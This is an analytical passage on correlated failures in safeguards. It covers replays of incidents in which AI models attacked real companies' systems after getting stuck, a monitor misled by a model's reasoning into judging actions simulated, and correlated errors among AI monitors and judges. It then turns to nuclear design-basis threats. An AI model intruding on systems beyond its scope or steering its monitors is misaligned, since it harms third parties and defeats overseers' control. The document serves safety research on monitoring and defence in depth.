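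Anthropic's follow-up experiments give some idea of how much these differences matter. Its researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points to see whether the model would do the same thing again.

Random sampling made some difference. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run had been lucky. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary test. At that rate, about 820 of 1,000 copies given such a task would do something severely harmful, so random variation offers little protection when the shared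 tendency is this strong.

The model version mattered more. In the same exercise, the figure was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. A company that ran its agents on several versions would have fewer simultaneous failures than one that ran them all on Mythos 5, though all of these versions had the problem.

Prompts could matter even more. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to interact with the real company's system 69% of the time. A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firm note from the user reduced it to zero. Timing also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Two deployments with identical instructions could therefore behave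 differently because one has been running longer.

Copies of a model also differ in their permissions and safeguards. The models in these tests ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions, and Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But every user of a public version relies on the same classifiers, so a shared bypass would remove that protection for all of them.

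One of Anthropic's monitors was less independent of the model it monitored than it seemed. The monitor reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor made the same mistake as the model because it had read the model's argument, which could happen even if the monitor were built on a completely different model.

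A single copy's decisions can also be correlated with each other. Suppose the research model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions. It then has a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions are instead perfectly correlated, so that a copy that carries on at first will always carry on, the chance stays at 5.5% however long it runs. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. An analyst estimating the damage from a long-running agent would need to find out how correlated its decisions are.

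### From incidents to a rate

Claude attacked real systems in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, but the resulting rate of about one in 23,500 would be a poor number to put in an event tree because four of the six were runs of the same exercise. In all four, Claude mistook the same real company for the fictional target. The alpha-factor method would record these runs as one event that affected four copies, which avoids exaggerating the evidence by counting four independent failures but still shows that copies repeated the mistake. The analyst would also need to know how many copies attempted the exercise and stayed within bounds.

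The average also mixes different situations. In all four incidents, the model turned to real systems after getting stuck or finding no easy way to reach its target. A tree for deployed agents should therefore have one branch for whether an agent faces an impossible task and can reach other people's systems, and another for what it does in that situation.

The first of these branches can itself link deployments. Suppose an outage at a cloud provider prevents 10,000 agents from finishing their work, and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking into something to get around the problem. The analyst should expect about 100 break-ins on the same day, even though no agent's decision affected another's.

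## Measuring how often different models and safeguards fail together

Instead of relying on copies of one model, a developer can add a different one. For example, a monitor from another company might catch an attack that the developer's own monitor misses. An event tree needs the second monitor's failure rate on the cases that the first has missed.

To estimate how often two monitors fail together, the developer can run both on the same attacks and count how many both miss. Suppose each misses 1% of 100,000 attacks. If the misses are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. A count close to 10 would suggest that the second monitor is a real backup, while a count close to 1,000 would mean that it catches almost nothing the first one misses.

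### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The usual argument for the method's reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

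Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

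This tenfold excess is an average over very different pairs. Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives the number of failures they should share by chance, which can be compared with the number they did share:

| Programs | Failures of each | Shared failures if independent | Actual shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
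| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 20 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000, but it failed on every input that made program 8 fail. In an event tree where program 20 backs up program 8, its failure probability once program 8 has failed should be 1, not 0.0009. Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently of each other. In each pair, the two programs were written by students at different universities, so separate origins were not enough to identify real backups.

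Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. If so, the faults left in two well-tested safeguards could be more alike than those in two untested ones.

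Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend beyond this one small program. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused those critics of inaccuracies. Forty years later, coding agents have made the experiment cheap to repeat.

### Programs that AI agents wrote

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models. Each model attempted the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

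Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system and in 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems. Changing the system therefore reduced the share of pairs with identical failures only from 65% to 55%.

The most common fault was again geometric. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a triangle with an angle greater than 90 degrees, a smaller circle can contain them.

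Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped when they took the majority answer within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell about threefold, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen about a thousandfold, to about 0.3.

Much of that improvement came from having some flawless programs. Of the groups, 68% made no mistakes, but most of those groups had at least two members that had never failed and could always outvote the third. Voting is useful if a developer can't tell which programs are flawless, but we can infer little from this result about what happens when every safeguard has flaws.

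The experiment covers a single specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming problems and 12 models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, made hardly any difference.

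Nogueira and colleagues also found stronger correlation on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Part of the increase may be because they had more edge-case tests, and their score rises with the number of tests. The finding is still worrying for safeguards, since attackers look for unusual inputs.

### Models that give the same wrong answers

Researchers can compare many more models using exam questions, because models get them wrong far more often than these programs failed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same answer.

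| Leaderboard | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. If both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 14 points more of their shared errors. Some of this could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two good models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

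These percentages can't be used as branch probabilities because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often the second model fails when the first one does. Agreement on the same wrong answer matters when models vote, because two models that make different mistakes can't form a majority. A monitor that only has to flag attacks can miss one only by not flagging it, so for two such monitors the developer needs to know how often both miss the same attack.

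Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity over all questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. Their starting point is the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, so the trend is more informative than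 the exact figures.

### Models that check other models

Similarity is a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

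Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. That figure overstates favouritism, because accurate models deserve better marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Kim and colleagues describe how a judge with no preference for related models can still give them higher scores, by marking a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

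Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that a developer could use to test an AI reviewer:

ratio = miss rate on the builder's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from an independent source

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the flaws that human testers plant in some code, but 30% of those that an AI programmer leaves there by accident. The ratio of the two miss rates is 3, so an event tree that used the 10% figure would predict only a third of the accidental flaws that get past the reviewer. The comparison is fair only if the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as the accidental ones. If they are easier, the ratio will be above 1 even if the reviewer and the programmer have no blind spots in common.

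### Whether different providers are enough

The simplest way to seek independence is to buy the second model from another company. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in a simulated financial market. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that the gap between the asset's price and its true value could explain. They then measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs.

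Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. That null result is weak evidence that providers don't matter, because at most about three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. Kim and colleagues studied far more models and found a small effect. Together, the two studies suggest that changing provider makes failures slightly less correlated but still far from independent.

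Ross and colleagues also show why adding more models has a limited benefit. If N models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. In their data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, of which the second part was 0.010. Averaging eight such models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent. Even an unlimited number of models would only reduce it to 0.010, about half the variance of a single model.

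In a second experiment, the models traded in a simulated market. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value when they did a larger share of the trading. But when every model read the same commentary falsely claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it seemed, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. Each of these markets contained copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the result is better evidence that a shared input is dangerous than that different companies' models share a flaw.

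If the name of the provider is a poor guide, a developer might look for a better one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two answers with similar patterns take up less space together than two unrelated ones. If x and y are the answers and C is compressed size, the distance between them is

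[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two answers each compress to 100 bytes, the distance between them is 0.5 if they compress to 150 bytes together and 0.9 if they compress to 190. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the answers' length and mix of characters.

Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted no further reduction. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and capability. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. A developer could use the measure to shortlist backups, since it needs only the models' outputs, but a tenth fewer errors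 is much less than the reduction expected if the models failed independently.

Two models can also have a hidden connection if both were distilled from the same teacher model, meaning trained on its outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that such models tend to share more of the teacher's weaknesses.

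### How the baseline changes the result

All of these comparisons depend on a baseline for independent failures, and a poor baseline can make independent failures look strongly correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three companies' models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every model's error for an event included the same outcome. If two forecasters independently chose random probabilities between 40% and 60%, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.99. The models may well share biases, but the 0.77 correlation doesn't measure how much.

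In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the more general objection that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues account for differences in model accuracy but not in question difficulty. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more than their accuracy predicts, even if they have nothing else in common. (Garg also worked on the study of leaderboards.)

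Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, it also shrank, but the models still clustered by family and developer, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity there is real.

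The measured correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared when they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and an analyst can detect the blind spot only by adding a model without it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independence. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance what the baseline may explain, rather than pick the one that fits best.

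### Why difficulty still counts in an event tree

This objection weakens claims about why models fail together more than it weakens claims that they fail together. Suppose two monitors each face 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are easy to detect and 100 are hard. Each monitor misses 2% of the easy attacks and 82% of the hard ones, and within each group their misses are independent.

| Attacks | Number | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both |
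|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 100 | 82 | 67.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 67.6 |

About 68 attacks get past both monitors. The monitors seem highly correlated against a baseline that ignores difficulty, which predicts 10 joint misses, but independent against one that includes difficulty, which predicts 67.6. With either baseline, the second monitor misses 68% of the attacks that the first one misses, so 68% is the figure to use on the event tree branch where both monitors fail.

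Ghanem gives the general formula, which goes back to work on N-version programming by Eckhardt and Lee. If b and t are the two failure probabilities for a given case, and the failures are independent once the case is known, then

P(both fail) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. Here it is 0.0676 − 0.01 = 0.0576, which accounts for most of the joint failures.

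The cause of the shared failures matters when the developer decides how to respond. If the monitors share a flaw from their training data, a differently trained monitor might catch the missed attacks. If the attacks are hard for any model that reads text to detect, the developer may need another kind of check, such as limits on an agent's permissions.

The ratio of actual to predicted joint misses also depends on the mix of cases. If attackers learn to make half of their attacks hard ones, the two monitors will jointly miss 336 attacks in 1,000 instead of 68. But the ratio will fall from 6.8 to 1.9, because each monitor will fail so often that 176 joint misses would be expected even if their failures were independent. A developer that tracked only the ratio would think its defences had become more independent, even though about five times as many attacks were getting through.

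### What an analyst should report

Jo and colleagues recommend justifying the choice of models, questions and baselines, repeating the analysis with every reasonable baseline, and investigating any disagreement between the results. For someone building an event tree, that suggests reporting:

- how many cases defeated both safeguards, only the first, only the second, and neither
- the second safeguard's failure rate on the cases that the first one missed, with a range that reflects the number of such cases
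- the joint failures that each baseline predicts, including one that allows for difficulty
- where the cases came from, and separate results for ordinary, difficult and deliberately hostile ones
- which other models or safeguards the analyst considered, and why they were left out

The four counts are the most important, because anyone who prefers another baseline can use them to redo the comparison.

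Baselines can also mislead when the shared decisions are correct. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But if every firm ranked the applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get none. An analyst can infer from the 20% that the models agree, but needs separate evidence that they are wrong.

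### Failures too rare to count

Joint failures of good safeguards should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000, independence predicts that both will miss one in a million. To confirm with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than that, an analyst would have to run about three million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

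The studies of AI models are even further from the failures that matter most. Exam questions measure common mistakes that do no harm. The simulated market has one asset and invented prices. Tieman and Markou leave the study of tool-using agents to future work. Two models could look independent on all of these tests and still share a rare weakness that lets someone use both for a serious crime.

Knight and Leveson's test of a million inputs comes closest to measuring rare failures, but the inputs were random, so it measures how often several programs would fail together by accident. An attacker would search for the two inputs that defeated eight programs, and could then use them every time.

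A developer can learn more from fewer tests by starting with attacks that have already beaten the first safeguard. If a red team collects 300 of these and the second safeguard stops them all, it probably misses no more than 1% of attacks of that kind. If the first safeguard misses one attack in 1,000, both would then miss at most about one in 100,000. This limit is ten times higher than the rate independence predicts, but it is based on test results. The red team should also try to beat both safeguards at once, since attacks designed for the first may be unusually easy for the second to catch.

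### Layers of defence

Some possible causes of joint failure have never occurred in a form that anyone could test. Dung and Mai (2025) look for these in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* by reasoning about techniques for aligning AI with human intentions. Developers often describe their approach as defence in depth, in which several layers of protection back each other up. Dung and Mai give an example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

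Even a small amount of correlation can greatly increase the probability of total failure. If a condition that defeats all ten layers had a 1% chance of occurring, the probability of total failure would be at least 1%, which is 100 million times the probability if the layers failed independently. Shared causes of failure, which the beta factor represents, have the same effect on backup pumps.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. These conditions include a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, AI systems colluding, capabilities advancing in sudden jumps, and checking a piece of work being about as hard as doing it.

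Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are cheap techniques that fit easily into how companies already train models. These three also share almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai judge that human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and that the other two are vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. The techniques with the most distinctive weaknesses tend to be expensive or to produce less capable systems, so companies have less reason to use them. One example is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

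Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and theoretical. They ran no experiments, and they mostly mark each technique as either vulnerable to a condition or not. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition could still fail at different times, and the analysis gives no probability for any of the conditions. It can't supply a number for an event tree, but it can help identify which branches to add. For example, faking good behaviour could have its own branch before the techniques it might defeat, like the branch for the attacker's skill in the three-safeguard tree.

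Dung and Mai also argue that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a developer has one layer that fails 10% of the time and can add one more. The first candidate fails 5% of the time, but every one of its failures coincides with a failure of the existing layer. The second fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing layer. Both layers would fail together 5% of the time with the first candidate but 2% of the time with the second, even though the second fails four times as often when tested alone.

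## How nuclear security uses a design-basis threat

There have been too few attacks on nuclear plants to measure how often terrorists attempt them, and the defences affect whether they try. Nuclear regulators therefore assess security without estimating how often attacks will happen. A government describes the attackers in a design-basis threat (DBT), and a facility's operator has to show that its defences would defeat them.

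### From intelligence to a list of attackers

The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidance for governments that want to write a DBT. The procedure in the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, which the agency revised in 2021, runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials collect information about possible attackers from intelligence agencies, police, operators and past incidents, and discard whatever isn't credible.
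2. They drop groups that couldn't cause unacceptable radiological harm. They may also drop groups with neither the motive nor the intention to cause it, though the guide urges caution if such a group is highly capable.
3. They sort the remaining groups into a few types of attacker and describe each type's numbers, skills, weapons, equipment and help from insiders.
4. They adjust these descriptions for policy reasons, such as cost, and for the features of particular facilities.
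5. The regulator gives the DBT to operators, who work out how such attackers might strike and design defences to stop them.
6. The regulator evaluates each operator's security plan. Officials review the threat regularly, perhaps every 12 to 18 months, and after any event that changes it.

The IAEA advises officials not to drop a group in the second step just because the existing defences would easily beat it. If they did, an operator could later remove those defences on the grounds that nothing in the DBT required them.

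The IAEA also warns against combining the largest group, the heaviest weapons and the best training that appear anywhere in the intelligence. The attributes should be ones that a real group could have together. Officials therefore have to judge how the attributes depend on each other, for example how well armed a group of a given size would be.

Some attackers are too strong for any operator to handle, so the government sets a threshold and takes the main responsibility for attackers above it. The operator may still have to help, for example by limiting the damage until soldiers arrive.

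In the United States, the public version of the DBT is in 10 CFR 73.1. For sabotage, it describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, can split into several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have an insider's help. It also includes cyberattacks and vehicle bombs on land and water. The number of attackers is secret. Under 10 CFR 50.13, operators have no duty to protect a plant against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Read literally, "other person" could include a terrorist group, so someone has to decide where the operator's duty ends.

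### What happens to the probability of attack

In the risk formula that Ezell and colleagues use, a design-basis threat (DBT) in effect sets the probability of attack to one for every attacker on the list, while the operator can treat that probability as zero for attackers above the threshold.

Suppose terrorists attack a plant once in 1,000 years on average, and the guards fail to stop 20% of attacks. A risk assessment would report one successful attack in 5,000 years, which a regulator might accept. Under a design-basis threat, the regulator ignores how rare attacks are and sees defences that fail one time in five against attackers they are supposed to defeat.

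This avoids much of the difficulty in the bioterrorism assessment, because nobody has to predict which plant terrorists will choose or how they will react to a new fence. But likelihood still matters when officials decide which groups are credible enough to include. They replace a probability they can't estimate well with a yes-or-no decision, which may not be any easier to get right.

The method also doesn't estimate total risk. Two plants can both meet the DBT even if one is a far more attractive target. An operator can't use the method to compare the value of ten more guards with that of another emergency pump.

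### Interruption and neutralisation

Security engineers usually measure how well a facility would withstand a given attack with the formula

P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

Interruption means that guards confront the attackers before they finish, and neutralisation means that the guards then stop them. To estimate the chance of interruption, an analyst traces the attackers' progress along a particular route. The IAEA asks for scenarios that include the time needed to get through each barrier and the chance of detection.

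Suppose attackers need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to a reactor's pumps, and guards need five minutes to block their way. The guards can block them in time only if they are detected in the first three minutes, for example by an alarm at the fence. Even good sensors after that point, such as one at the last door, two minutes from the pumps, would raise the alarm too late.

The formula looks like a two-step event tree, and dependence causes the same problems in it. The neutralisation term has to be the guards' success rate in the attacks they interrupt. If they win 95% of fights after an early alarm and 60% after a late one, and half of the attacks they interrupt have late alarms, the correct figure is 77.5%. An exercise in which the guards always got an early alarm would give 95% instead.

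The interruption term can also hide dependence. Suppose the fence has two sensors that each detect 90% of intruders. If they fail independently, at least one detects an intruder 99% of the time. If the guards then stop 90% of the attacks they interrupt, the defence is 89% effective. But if an insider switches off both sensors from the control room in one attack out of five, the chance of interruption falls to 79% and the effectiveness to 71%.

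If a DBT includes an insider who can disable alarms, the operator has to examine the attack in which the insider does so, instead of averaging it with the other four. In that attack, nothing at the fence detects the intruders in time, so the effectiveness is zero. An operator who saw this result would know to separate the controls for the two sensors, whereas one who saw only the 71% average might hire more guards, who would not help if no alarm went off.

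A DBT also fixes the attackers' skill, so a changing mix of attackers can't distort the later steps as it did in the three-safeguard tree.

### Why a US committee advised against PRA

Congress wanted to know whether PRA could improve security at the sites that hold US nuclear weapons and the material for making them. Costs there had risen sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and earlier reviews had found the security neither resilient nor adaptive. The National Research Council's response, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), recommended against using PRA to design security for the sites "at this time".

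The main reason was that analysts had no comprehensive basis for defining the strategies attackers might use or the probability that each would succeed. More precise risk calculations would therefore not improve planning much.

The first half of this objection doesn't directly affect a DBT, which needs no probability for each strategy. The second half does, because an operator still has to judge whether the defence would hold. The effectiveness formula gives a result for each scenario, but it can't show whether the scenarios include the one real attackers would choose.

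The committee still saw a use for some of the techniques PRA specialists use. It recommended analysing the whole security system, including how protective measures depend on one another, which it considered a weak point of existing practice. It also thought studying the uncertainties in each part of the system could help officials decide where to spend a limited budget. It didn't prescribe a particular method.

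Most of the National Research Council's other advice was about how to imagine attacks. It wanted officials to start from a range of specific goals that attackers might have, and to use creative methods to invent scenarios. It also wanted each site to track what information an attacker could obtain about it. The site could then look for the plans that would seem best to someone with that information, much as modellers do when they treat the attacker's choice as an output of the model.

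### What mock attacks have found

Regulators can also test a defence with a force-on-force exercise, which uses equipment similar to laser tag. A team playing the attackers in the DBT tries to reach and "destroy" a plant's safety equipment while the guards try to stop them. The NRC has run these exercises at US power plants since 1991.

Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants by 1998, and that mock attackers did enough simulated damage to cause a meltdown at 27 of them (47%), even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for decades.

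The NRC stopped the programme that summer under pressure from the industry. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, objected formally, and the agency restarted the programme after the dispute reached the press. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to test each plant every three years. Lyman says that performance has improved significantly since then, but that about 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year.

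The improvement is probably real, because after 2001 the NRC increased the number of attackers that guards had to beat. The recent figure of 5 to 10% is ambiguous, though. If Lyman means the share of plants tested in a year that fail, it is the failure rate against the mock attack. If Lyman means the share of all plants, the failure rate is about 15 to 30%, because only about a third of plants are tested in any year.

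Neither rate would be a good branch probability for a real attack. Guards know roughly when an exercise will happen, and nobody dies in it. The mock attackers also stay within the DBT, so the results provide no information about stronger attackers.

The exercises are also too rare to measure how secure an individual plant is. The NRC has completed seven rounds since Congress acted. Even if a plant passed all seven, its chance of failing each exercise could have been as high as 35% (the 95% upper confidence bound, assuming the chance stayed the same and the exercises were independent). A failed exercise is more informative, because the operator learns of a route that attackers could use.

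### Attackers who aren't on the list

According to Lyman, the main worries before September 2001 were vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults. Hijacked airliners were a new kind of threat. The NRC responded by increasing the assumed size of the attacking force, but it has never required operators to defend against attacks by jets or drones.

The list is meant to change over time. The IAEA advises governments to consider capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, and to assume a somewhat worse threat than the evidence suggests. It also recommends preparing extra measures that operators can introduce quickly when a new threat appears. These precautions help with gradual changes, such as attackers getting better weapons, but they help less against an attack that nobody has thought of.

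A defence strong enough for the attackers in the DBT can also handle fewer people with the same weapons and skills. It may not handle a smaller group with different ones, because attackers can't all be ranked on a single scale of strength. For example, two people with an armed drone might get past a defence that would stop twenty people with rifles.

The method relies on the government to defend against attackers who exceed the design-basis threat. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a University of Texas working paper, argue that in many cases it does not, which can leave no one with a plan for those attackers.

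### Pressure to make the threat affordable

Operators must spend more on security when the design-basis threat lists more attacker capabilities. The IAEA accepts that officials may reduce the assumed capabilities after weighing the cost of security against its benefits. For example, they can compare a nuclear plant with a chemical works that could cause equally severe harm, and ask whether society is spending too much on one of them.

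Kirkham and Kuperman object that the US government artificially lowers the design-basis threat to what operators can manage. They accept that some private companies can't afford to defeat a stronger force, but they think the government should then pay for the extra protection instead of assuming a weaker attacker.

Their argument is persuasive because the two approaches give officials different information. If a plant can defeat ten attackers and the evidence points to fifteen, a DBT of fifteen reveals the shortfall, and the government can decide whether to cover it. With a DBT of ten, the plant passes its tests, and anyone who sees only the results will think it is safe from the real threat.

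Officials still have to consider cost at some point, since no government can protect every site against everything. The IAEA's procedure would be easier to defend if officials recorded the threat they believed existed separately from the part they made operators responsible for protecting against.

### Planning around the defences

Governments keep the exact contents of a DBT secret because attackers who learned them could bring one more person than the guards expect, or a weapon that isn't on the list. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether officials have set the DBT too low.

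Attackers can also look for an easier target. Kirkham and Kuperman complain that the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense use different DBTs, so sites holding equivalent nuclear material can have different levels of security. Suppose one such site would stop 95% of attacks and another 70%. Attackers who choose at random would succeed 17.5% of the time. Those who can tell which site is weaker would succeed 30% of the time, even if the stronger site improved to 99%.

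The two authors recommend a single DBT for every facility where an attack could be catastrophic. They argue that the government doesn't know enough about the consequences of different attacks, or about what terrorists value, to justify setting different DBTs. The IAEA instead advises tailoring the threat to each facility. Some tailoring is reasonable, since attackers could use boats to reach a plant on a river but not one in a desert. But when two sites hold the same material, it is much harder to justify assuming that terrorists will send a smaller team to one of them.

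Game theory is a more direct way to model attackers who choose their targets. But Kirkham and Kuperman doubt that using it would necessarily improve how resources are spent, because it has theoretical and practical limits of its own. Someone would have to supply the attackers' goals and beliefs, as in the game models of bioterrorism.

Those beliefs can be wrong in ways that no model would predict. Members of al Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001. According to Lyman, they decided against it partly because they wrongly thought the airspace around it was protected. One advantage of a DBT is that it doesn't count this kind of luck as protection.

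### Operators take over the exercises

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop running force-on-force exercises. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will lead them, with the agency observing, after the current three-year round ends in 2028. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant, but the operator will have a say in how the mock attackers plan the attack and break in. Inspection time for the exercises will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

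The agency will also stop labelling exercise outcomes as "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, expects both sides to learn more if they worry less about who won. He told Nuclear News that involving operators will also make the scenarios more realistic, because they know their own plants best.

Realism is a reasonable aim, since real attackers might have an insider's knowledge of the plant. But an operator that helps plan the attack also has an interest in its failing. When the industry made a similar proposal before the 2001 attacks, Orrik dismissed it as "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

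Lyman considers the new decision legally dubious because of the 2005 law, and says the NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners this option. Nuclear News presents the decision as part of an overhaul that the staff recommended.

Dropping the labels could make the exercises more useful for training but less useful as evidence. Without a recorded result, outsiders will struggle to calculate a failure rate or see whether it rises once operators are in charge.

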